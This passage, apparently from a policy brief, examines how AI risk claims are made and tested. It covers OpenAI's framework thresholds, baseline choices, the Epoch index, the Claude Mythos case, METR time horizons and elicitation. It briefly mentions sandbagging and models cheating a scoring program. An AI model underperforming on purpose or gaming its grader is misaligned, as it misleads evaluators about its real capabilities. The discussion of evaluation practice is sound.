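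The brief is mainly about developers who claim too much, but in risk claims, understating what a model can do matters too. A company can accurately report that its model failed a particular hacking test and leave readers to conclude that the model can't help a hacker. Salaudeen and colleagues propose a requirement that would help with both problems. Before anyone deploys a system in a critical area such as healthcare, its developer would have to state which claims its evaluations are meant to support and why the evaluations are valid evidence for those claims.

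### How developers write thresholds

Several AI companies publish their thresholds in safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm, and that harm must be severe. The risk must be "net new", meaning that people couldn't bring about the same outcome with existing tools. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria.

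Each of these areas has a High threshold, for capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and a Critical threshold, for those that create a new route. A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This wording specifies the actor, the task and the comparison, but uses the word "meaningful" in place of a success rate and a budget.

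OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement show how hard it is to define a threshold that is precise and can also be detected early. OpenAI would call a model Critical if it produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept this up for several months. Anyone with access to the company's records could check that, but only once the acceleration was well under way. The alternative trigger, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", should come sooner, but people could argue for a long time about whether a model qualified.

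The Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes what a model can do to well-protected systems without human guidance, and uses no comparison group. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was about to release. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded, using better evidence from further tests, that Astra met the same threshold. It was the first OpenAI model to do so.

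OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to satisfy Californian and European law, records that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. This is the more cautious way to treat an inconclusive test, but the passage describes past practice and does not commit the company to continuing it. The framework also has a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The meaning of an OpenAI finding of no "severe" risk therefore depends on which definition the company was using.

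Pre-set scores have a limited role in these decisions. OpenAI gives its automated tests "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a given level. A group of senior staff then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. This is sensible because a single benchmark can mislead, but it means outsiders can't predict the decision from the scores.

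Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework covers only dangers that somebody has already named and can measure. Insisting on testable claims does have this drawback. OpenAI reduces it somewhat with a second list of capabilities that need more research, including sandbagging and acting for long periods without direction, but that list is also limited to dangers somebody has already named.

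Other companies' frameworks have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with careful testers but a vague document would score badly. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that the immaturity of the science doesn't explain all of the vagueness.

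### The baseline decides the size of the gap

Using 2021 as the point of comparison has a large effect on OpenAI's results. The "net new" criterion gives that year only as an example of what "existing tools" might mean, but the High threshold for biology and chemistry uses it as a fixed baseline, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats that baseline. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so the baseline predates the general use of capable chatbots.

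How much a new model appears to help with a dangerous task depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, novices succeed 5% of the time with the internet alone, 8% with existing AI models and 9% with the new model. The new model adds 4 percentage points compared with the internet alone, but 1 point compared with existing models. These are relative increases of 80% and 12.5%, so a journalist and the developer could truthfully report very different figures.

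Which figure to use depends on the decision. If the existing models will remain available regardless, withholding the new one prevents only the last 10 successes. For deciding whether models of this kind need safeguards at all, the relevant figure is the 40.

The difference grows with time. Suppose everyone agrees that a 10% success rate would be unacceptable, and each release adds one point. Three releases have raised the rate from 5% to 8%, and the new model is the fourth.

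| Release | Success rate | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 8% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Fourth (the new model) | 9% | 1 point | 4 points |
| Fifth | 10% | 1 point | 5 points |
| Tenth | 15% | 1 point | 10 points |

A developer whose rule forbids any release that adds more than 2 points will approve all ten. After the tenth, novices succeed three times as often as they did with the internet alone. Their success rate passed the agreed threshold at the fifth release, which a rule that measures from the fixed baseline would have stopped. The same problem arises when a critic of regulation asks for evidence of marginal risk, because each release may add very little even as the total risk grows.

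Small steps are also very hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a trial needs about 12,200 people in each group to distinguish 8% from 9% (7.84 × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.09 × 0.91) ÷ 0.01²). It needs only about 630 in each group to distinguish 5% from 9%. A developer that compares each model only with the last one will therefore nearly always find "no significant difference", even when each model is more dangerous than the one before.

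A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. Nobody can recreate the internet of 2021 exactly. Search engines now offer AI-written answers, so forbidding a control group to use AI tools only approximates the older conditions. As models improve, almost every new one will exceed a threshold based on 2021, and the threshold will no longer help anyone choose between them. Developers would do best to report both gaps and use the fixed one to decide whether safeguards are due.

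OpenAI keeps its thresholds fixed but allows its safeguards to change. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The announcement is valuable because it prevents OpenAI from relaxing its requirements in secret. But being more protective than the least careful company is a weak standard if that company keeps getting less careful. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that standards could weaken collectively as a result, which is the problem of the ten releases repeated across several companies.

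OpenAI may soon change some of these rules. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would develop the framework further to suit more capable models.

### Comparing systems with each other

Comparing a model with existing ones requires a way to rank them. A single benchmark works poorly over long periods because leading models eventually get nearly everything right, which leaves their scores too close together near the maximum. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

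The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. In the usual form of such a model, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, using models that have taken several of the same tests to link those tests. As a result, success on a hard benchmark raises a model's index more than success on an easy one. Scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about a model's capability, since a wide range of capabilities would produce them.

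Only differences between scores have meaning, because Epoch AI chose the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. These differences can be converted into time. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7, and its o3, released four months later, scored 147.1. At 14 points a year, that 4.4-point gap equals just under four months of progress.

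Small gaps between scores need care because the 90% confidence interval for o1-mini, another early reasoning model, runs from 133.0 to 138.0, a range equal to more than four months of progress. Equal steps on the index also need not be equal steps on other measures. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. If that relation held, a steady gain of 14 points a year would multiply the time horizon by about seven each year.

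The lag of open-weight models can be estimated in the same way, by counting the months since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. At the recent rate, the Singapore Consensus range of 3 to 12 months would correspond to 3.5 to 14 points. Epoch warns that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the true lag is longer than the estimate. Someone who assumes the shorter lag will prepare too early, which is usually less harmful than preparing too late.

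The lag in general ability may differ from the lag in the specific ability that a harm requires. Epoch notes that a highly specialised model can have a low index and still be very capable in its own field. It therefore publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and for most risk claims one of these is a better guide than the general index. All of these indices can show that one model is ahead of another, but none identifies the level at which a given harm becomes possible, so somebody still has to work out whether either model is capable enough to be dangerous.

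### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The announcement relied on all three kinds of comparison. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic wrote that AI models could now outperform all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In its report on the model, Anthropic described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also argued that the model's ability to exploit flaws was great enough to threaten widely used software, so the industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, who would use the model for defence in a programme called Project Glasswing.

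The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found the restriction reasonable. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Others suspected marketing. As a testable claim, "all but the most skilled humans" has a task and a comparison, but in that short form it has no success rate and no limit on the time or money either side may spend.

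The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag exercises and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. AISI called the model a step up, in a field where performance was already rising quickly. The journalist Tom Quinn pointed out that the tests showed the model could attack vulnerable networks, but AISI could not determine whether it could attack well-defended ones. The results therefore support a claim about poorly protected organisations, but neither establish nor refute the broader claim that alarmed people.

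Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June, reviews the public evidence and describes the sceptics' case. Sceptics had argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks, and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. Neither point is strong, because two models can get similar scores on a test that is too easy to separate them, and a few weeks without a catastrophe is little evidence about the risk of such a rare event.

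Epoch split the claim in two, since finding a flaw and exploiting it are different tasks. On exploitation, it found a large jump. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 and about seven months ahead of the trend, which would have produced a model this good at exploitation in about November 2026. The seven-month figure measures how early the ability came, not how much damage it could do. It also shows roughly how much time the restriction might gain if competitors kept to the trend. Less than five months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached OpenAI's own Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The two companies used different tests, so this doesn't establish when OpenAI caught up, but it suggests that the head start was short.

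Epoch thought the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Glasswing's partners reported many more flaws than before, but they had also begun to spend much more money looking for them. If a team spends ten times as much and finds ten times as many flaws, its new model may be no better than its old one. To separate the effect of the model from that of the spending, someone would have to give an earlier model the same budget and the same software to search. That comparison matters for judging how far Mythos Preview was ahead of other models, but it matters less to the software's owner, who has to worry about what an attacker with both a good model and a large budget could find.

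## Measuring a system against people

Anthropic's claim that AI models can outperform "all but the most skilled humans" at finding software flaws depends on measuring people as well as models. Evaluators have to recruit people, pay them, set them the task and record how they do. A mistake in this human baseline changes the apparent gap between people and models as much as a mistake in testing the model does.

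### Choosing the people

Some baselines count how many answers people get right, as in the comparisons of models with virologists. Others, including those of METR, the testing organisation behind the time horizon, record how long people take. These times can depend heavily on who does the task. METR once compared outside contractors with its own engineers on problems from its own codebase. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that the engineers, who maintained that code, were 5 to 18 times faster. If a model completes a task that takes a contractor five hours, it may be doing work that would take a maintainer an hour or less.

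The right comparison group depends on the claim. A company that wants to replace its maintainers should compare the model with maintainers. A security official worried about attackers who have never seen the target's code would learn more from comparing it with the contractors.

Pay can also affect how long people take. METR paid contractors $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, and Witkin objects that an hourly rate rewards slowness. Suppose an engineer earns $80 for every hour spent on a task that takes people four hours on average. Success earns a $160 bonus (half the hourly rate times the average time) however long the engineer takes, and only the fastest person gets another $320. An engineer who doesn't expect to be fastest has a reason to work slowly, but only if no other task is available. If one is, the engineer could finish and earn the same $80 an hour on it, plus a second success bonus.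 The objection is plausible, but nobody has measured how much the pay scheme lengthened the times.

METR also averages only the successful attempts when it estimates how long a task takes people, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose four engineers try a task, two finish in 4 and 9 hours, and the other two give up after 12. The geometric mean of the two successes (the square root of 4 × 9) is 6 hours, although half of the engineers would have needed more than 12. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. Leaving out failures therefore makes models look less capable, which is the opposite of the effect of using contractors who are slow or unfamiliar with the work.

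Contractors hired for a human baseline generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. This makes the comparison fair but a little artificial, since people at work can ask a colleague or use an AI assistant. Allowing an assistant would make the baseline more realistic today, but the baseline would then partly measure the assistant and would change whenever a better one came out.

The number of people timed matters more for any single task than for the overall trend. METR's first study used 286 successful attempts on the 97 tasks in its main set, about three per task, and many were by the same people. ErnestScribbler's figures suggest that one person's time typically differs from the average by a factor of about 2.3. With three people, the typical error in the average falls to a factor of about 1.6 (2.3 raised to the power 1/√3), so a task recorded at 5 hours could easily be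 a 3-hour or an 8-hour task. Over many tasks, such errors partly cancel. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the confidence intervals for models' horizons widened by only 14%. A bias that affects every task in the same direction doesn't cancel, and one as large as the spread between people would move all the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Readers can judge these choices only if the developer reports them. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. They should also report any differences between the human test and the AI test, and justify comparing, say, a model's average score with something other than the human average. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate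 or infeasible, and give another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A percentage score depends on how hard the questions happen to be. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed expressing a model's ability as a length of human work instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

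1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. Where there are no reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a trial run of the task.
2. It gives the model a "scaffold", software that lets it use tools and work through many steps, and adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks.
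3. The model attempts each test task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program, and check that it had a large enough budget of text to work with.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds the time at which that chance is 50%.

The curve in the last step is a logistic regression. If *t* is the human time for a task and *p* is the model's probability of success, then

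ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. METR estimates α, which is higher for more capable models, and β, the slope, which determines how fast the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At *p* = 50% the left-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is *h* = 2^(α/β). Substituting *h* into the equation gives

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(β log₂(*t*/*h*))).

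A model with a 12-hour horizon and an assumed slope of 0.6 should complete a 1.5-hour task, which is three doublings shorter than the horizon, with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.8)), or 86%. For a 48-hour task, which is two doublings longer, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(1.2)), or 23%. A second model with the same horizon but a slope of 1.0 would have probabilities of 95% and 12% on the same two tasks.

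| Human time for the task | Success with slope 0.6 | Success with slope 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 86% | 95% |
| 6 hours | 65% | 73% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 35% | 27% |
| 48 hours | 23% | 12% |

Two models can have the same 50% horizon even if the first is more likely to succeed on very long tasks and the second is more reliable on short ones. An employer might prefer the second, but an attacker who needs only one success on a very long task would prefer the first.

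METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. With a slope of 0.6, the 12-hour model's 80% horizon would be about 2.4 hours, a fifth as long. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the ratio in METR's early results at about a quarter, which implies a slope of roughly 0.7. If the curve with a slope of 0.6 held up to 99% success, the 12-hour model's 99% horizon would be under four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

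### What the number means

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is for people, not how long a model works alone. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

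The 50% is also easy to misread, because it is an average across tasks rather than the chance of success on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker can try again, so the difference matters when assessing misuse. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, an attacker could solve 97% of the tasks with five attempts at each. But because GPT-5 failed every time on about a third, even a very large number of attempts might not solve much more than two thirds.

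Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3, then among the best, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Projecting the trend forward requires a forecast, but even the time horizon of current models becomes hard to measure once they can do most of the tasks.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the test's ceiling

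Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

The interval is so wide because METR needs both successes and failures to locate the 50% point. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained to show where its success rate would fall. METR (2026) had recently enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of these took people eight hours or longer, and the longest took about 30 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an estimate of 14 and a half hours to something like 8 or 20.

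Going from 5 hours to 66 takes about 3.7 doublings, or roughly 13 months of progress even at the fastest rate METR has reported. The result therefore couldn't establish whether progress had accelerated, although many people took it as a sign that it had. It did support the more modest claim that Opus 4.6 could do about half of software tasks around five hours long. The upper end matters more for a claim of safety, and the test provided almost no reassurance there. METR acknowledged the problem in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

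The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but people have to do those too. Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and that many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost more than a million dollars. At $50 an hour it would cost $160,000, so the estimate assumes much better-paid specialists. At either rate, the cost rises in proportion to the horizon, which doubles every few months.

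### The November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on a new set of tasks, some much longer than before, and METR published the results on 20 November 2026 in the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

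The human side of this comparison is weaker than before because human times in the new set are mostly estimates, as Faisal also reports. In the previous set of 228 tasks, METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29%. Using estimates was probably unavoidable given the cost, but a "week-long task" may therefore be one that an expert thinks would take a week. Experts may misjudge long tasks, and any consistent error in their estimates would carry over to the horizon.

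METR also tried tasks that a program can't score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Apparently, a design can come close to METR's standard without being one it would use.

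Models remain weaker at research judgement than at coding, partly because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer, so it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. METR has only a few judgement tasks, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on them to stay hard to establish. Anyone who uses the time horizon to predict when AI could take over AI research therefore has good data on coding but very little on research judgement.

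### Does twice the time mean twice the difficulty?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ *t* in the formula with a flexible curve, *f*(log₂ *t*), which converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve can rise steeply in some places and stay nearly flat in others. They fitted one curve to the data for all the systems.

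The relationship between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for AI was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that took people 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for AI than one that took 3. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

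METR's recordings of its contractors suggest a possible explanation. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the contractors spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Two tasks of different recorded lengths could therefore involve about the same amount of work on the task itself.

To test whether the flexible curve was a real improvement, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it on some groups of related tasks and used it to predict results on the others. They compared it with a version of METR's method that uses one slope for all systems and had done better than METR's original. The flexible curve predicted better on all twelve of their measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The old and new methods nearly agreed for the most capable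 systems, so the reanalysis changes the estimated horizons of earlier systems more than those of current ones.

A second model in the paper estimates how difficult each task is for AI, which helps explain the all-or-nothing pattern in GPT-5's results. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, the shared-slope method would predict the same result on every attempt in about 60% of sets of runs, but the actual figure was 83%. Six attempts by one system at one task therefore provide much less information than six attempts at different tasks.

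Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's general ability across all the tasks, without converting it into human time. When they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's chart, the two sets of numbers were almost identical (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). This partly supports METR's numbers, which remain useful for ranking systems and following progress. But they may measure general software ability better than they measure the length of task a system can do, so there is less reason to take "12 hours" literally.

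Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that nothing guarantees a straight line beyond the tasks measured so far, which went up to about 30 hours. If the curve is flat between, say, 40 and 200 hours, a model that reaches 40 hours could soon reach 200 with little further improvement. If it is steep there, horizons could stall while models keep improving.

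### Are the tasks like real work?

Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks represent real ones. Witkin thinks they don't, and concludes that METR's chart can't be fixed. Much of the evidence about the tasks comes from METR's own papers. A program scores every task, so the tasks leave little room for judgement. They involve no other people or AI agents, seldom penalise a single mistake, and take place in settings that change only when the system changes them. METR rated its first set of tasks for "messiness", a measure of how far they resembled real work in such ways, and no model it tested at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its headline result.

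METR did not comment on Witkin's article, but it accepts much of the criticism when describing its method. It says that its tasks are cleaner than real work, that systems did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests. It defends self-contained tasks as fair to both people and AI, and recommends reading a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. On this reading, an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work, let alone automate all jobs. This is a reasonable answer for careful readers, but it doesn't help the many people who have seen only the chart.

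METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also examined tasks outside software, including self-driving and operating a computer, though the data were often less robust. It found similar exponential trends, but the lengths of the horizons differed greatly between domains. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A time horizon means little where tasks that take people longer aren't reliably harder for AI. Human time was a poor guide to AI success in understanding video, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a later study that found the same across a wide range of economic tasks.

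Witkin also warns that models may have seen the answers. METR took most of its longer tasks from a collection in which about 34% of the tasks had public solutions. METR requires the companies that host open models not to retain data from its private tasks, but this doesn't help where solutions were already public. Memorised answers would inflate scores on some tasks more than on others, so they could distort the trend in measured capability as well as its level.

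Errors in the human times change the chart's level but not its growth rate if every time is wrong by the same factor. Supporters of the chart often argue from this that the errors don't matter much, but the growth rate also changes if the factor varies with task length. Suppose METR records one task at 1 hour and another at 16, but people familiar with the work would take 30 minutes and 4 hours. Moving from the first task to the second would then take three doublings of the horizon instead of four, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 4.8 months.

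ErnestScribbler tested several such errors and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. That is good evidence against Witkin's view that the chart supports no meaningful conclusions. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, because METR hasn't released the necessary data. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and the true growth is faster than reported. Witkin suspects the opposite, that using specialists would reduce the times for long tasks most. Nobody has settled this yet, but METR could test it by having specialists repeat a sample of short and long tasks.

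*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), a newer criticism, uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their employees gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimates a time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine and six hours. Naam derived the longer estimates from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so part of the difference could come from the conversion.

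Some of the 33-fold difference could also come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection Naam discusses. METR removes or repairs broken tasks, but employees sometimes ask for things that are impossible or badly described. If 15% of requests are like this, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, that alone would shorten the 80% horizon about fivefold. This would explain only part of the difference, so most of Naam's point would still hold.

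Direct trials on real work support Naam's view of current AI capability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

How much this criticism matters for a risk claim depends on the harm. It is strongest against the claim that AI can replace researchers or office workers, whose tasks are often vague and whose results are hard to check. Some steps in a cyberattack are closer to METR's tasks, because an exploit either works or doesn't, and an attacker can practise on a copy of the software, where mistakes have no consequences. The time horizon may be a fair guide to how well a model can do those steps. Staying undetected inside a well-defended network is much messier, because the defenders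 respond and one mistake can end the attack. A horizon measured on clean tasks is more likely to overstate what a model could do there.

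## Drawing out what a system can do: elicitation and red-teaming

The same model can get very different scores on the same tasks, depending on how much help and computing time testers give it. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI raised the amount of text a model could process on each cybersecurity task from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million (a token is a word or part of a word). The estimated time horizon of the same leading models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. These estimates are for an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%.

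### Why a score is a floor

A test records what a model did under one set of conditions. A model that solves a task without cheating can do that task, but one that fails might have succeeded with a clearer prompt, an additional tool or another hour. A score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, and the score alone doesn't show how much higher that ability is.

Testers can learn more by increasing the computing time in steps and plotting the score at each one. According to AISI, if the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. A flat curve is more informative, but it shows only that more computing time doesn't help with that set-up, and a new tool could still raise the score.

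*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". This matters most for safety claims. A developer who tests a model without tools and reports that it can't break into a network has shown only that the model didn't break in without them.

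### What raises a score

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual elicitation techniques. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts. They can give it tools, such as a command line or internet access, and a scaffold that makes it check and revise its work. They can also generate several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of the model criticise each other. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance by the same amount as using 5 to 20 times more training compute.

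Some of the largest gains in test scores come from fixing trivial faults. A model may give a correct answer in a format that the scoring program rejects. The company that hosts a model may also run a compressed version that performs worse than the original. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from a group of government testing bodies, therefore recommends a small trial run to check that results roughly match published ones.

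The best recent measurements concern computing time and repeated submissions. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. They ran each model ten times on each task, with much larger compute budgets than usual and no limit on the number of answers it could submit. In half the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right.

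| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
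| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two kinds of gain overlap because each new submission uses tokens, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath figure is also less reliable than it looks. McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so the gain of 11.7 points amounts to about one and a half problems, and it varied widely between models.

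More computing time can improve scores on software tasks, even though the gain on SWE-Bench Pro was tiny. Testers already allow a lot of it on that benchmark, and the larger budget was less than double the usual one. When AISI compared budgets of 1 million and 10 million tokens, scores on the two software benchmarks were about 25% higher with the larger budget. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the small usual budget, probably because a model can't check medical advice the way it can test a program by running it.

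Larger token budgets helped newer models more than older ones, so a test with a fixed budget tends to understate the capabilities of the newest models most. Safety decisions usually concern these models. A fixed budget also cuts off the longest tasks first, since tasks that take people longer generally take models more tokens. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

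One run at this scale is affordable, but the cost of many runs adds up. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so steady gains require exponentially more spending.

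### Extra training

Testers can also train a model further before they test it, but the training may teach it something new, which makes it less clear what the test measured. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that raises the likelihood of behaviour the model could already produce from training that adds behaviour it couldn't have reached before. The type of training doesn't determine which of these happens. Good worked examples can teach a model things it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only strengthen what was already there.

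For a risk claim, this distinction matters less than whether an attacker could do the same training. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain an open-weight model, so its developer should count both kinds of gain. If a company keeps the weights secure and doesn't let customers retrain the model, an attacker can't obtain either kind of gain, but the company still needs to consider what would happen if someone stole the weights.

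### A 5% chance, twenty times

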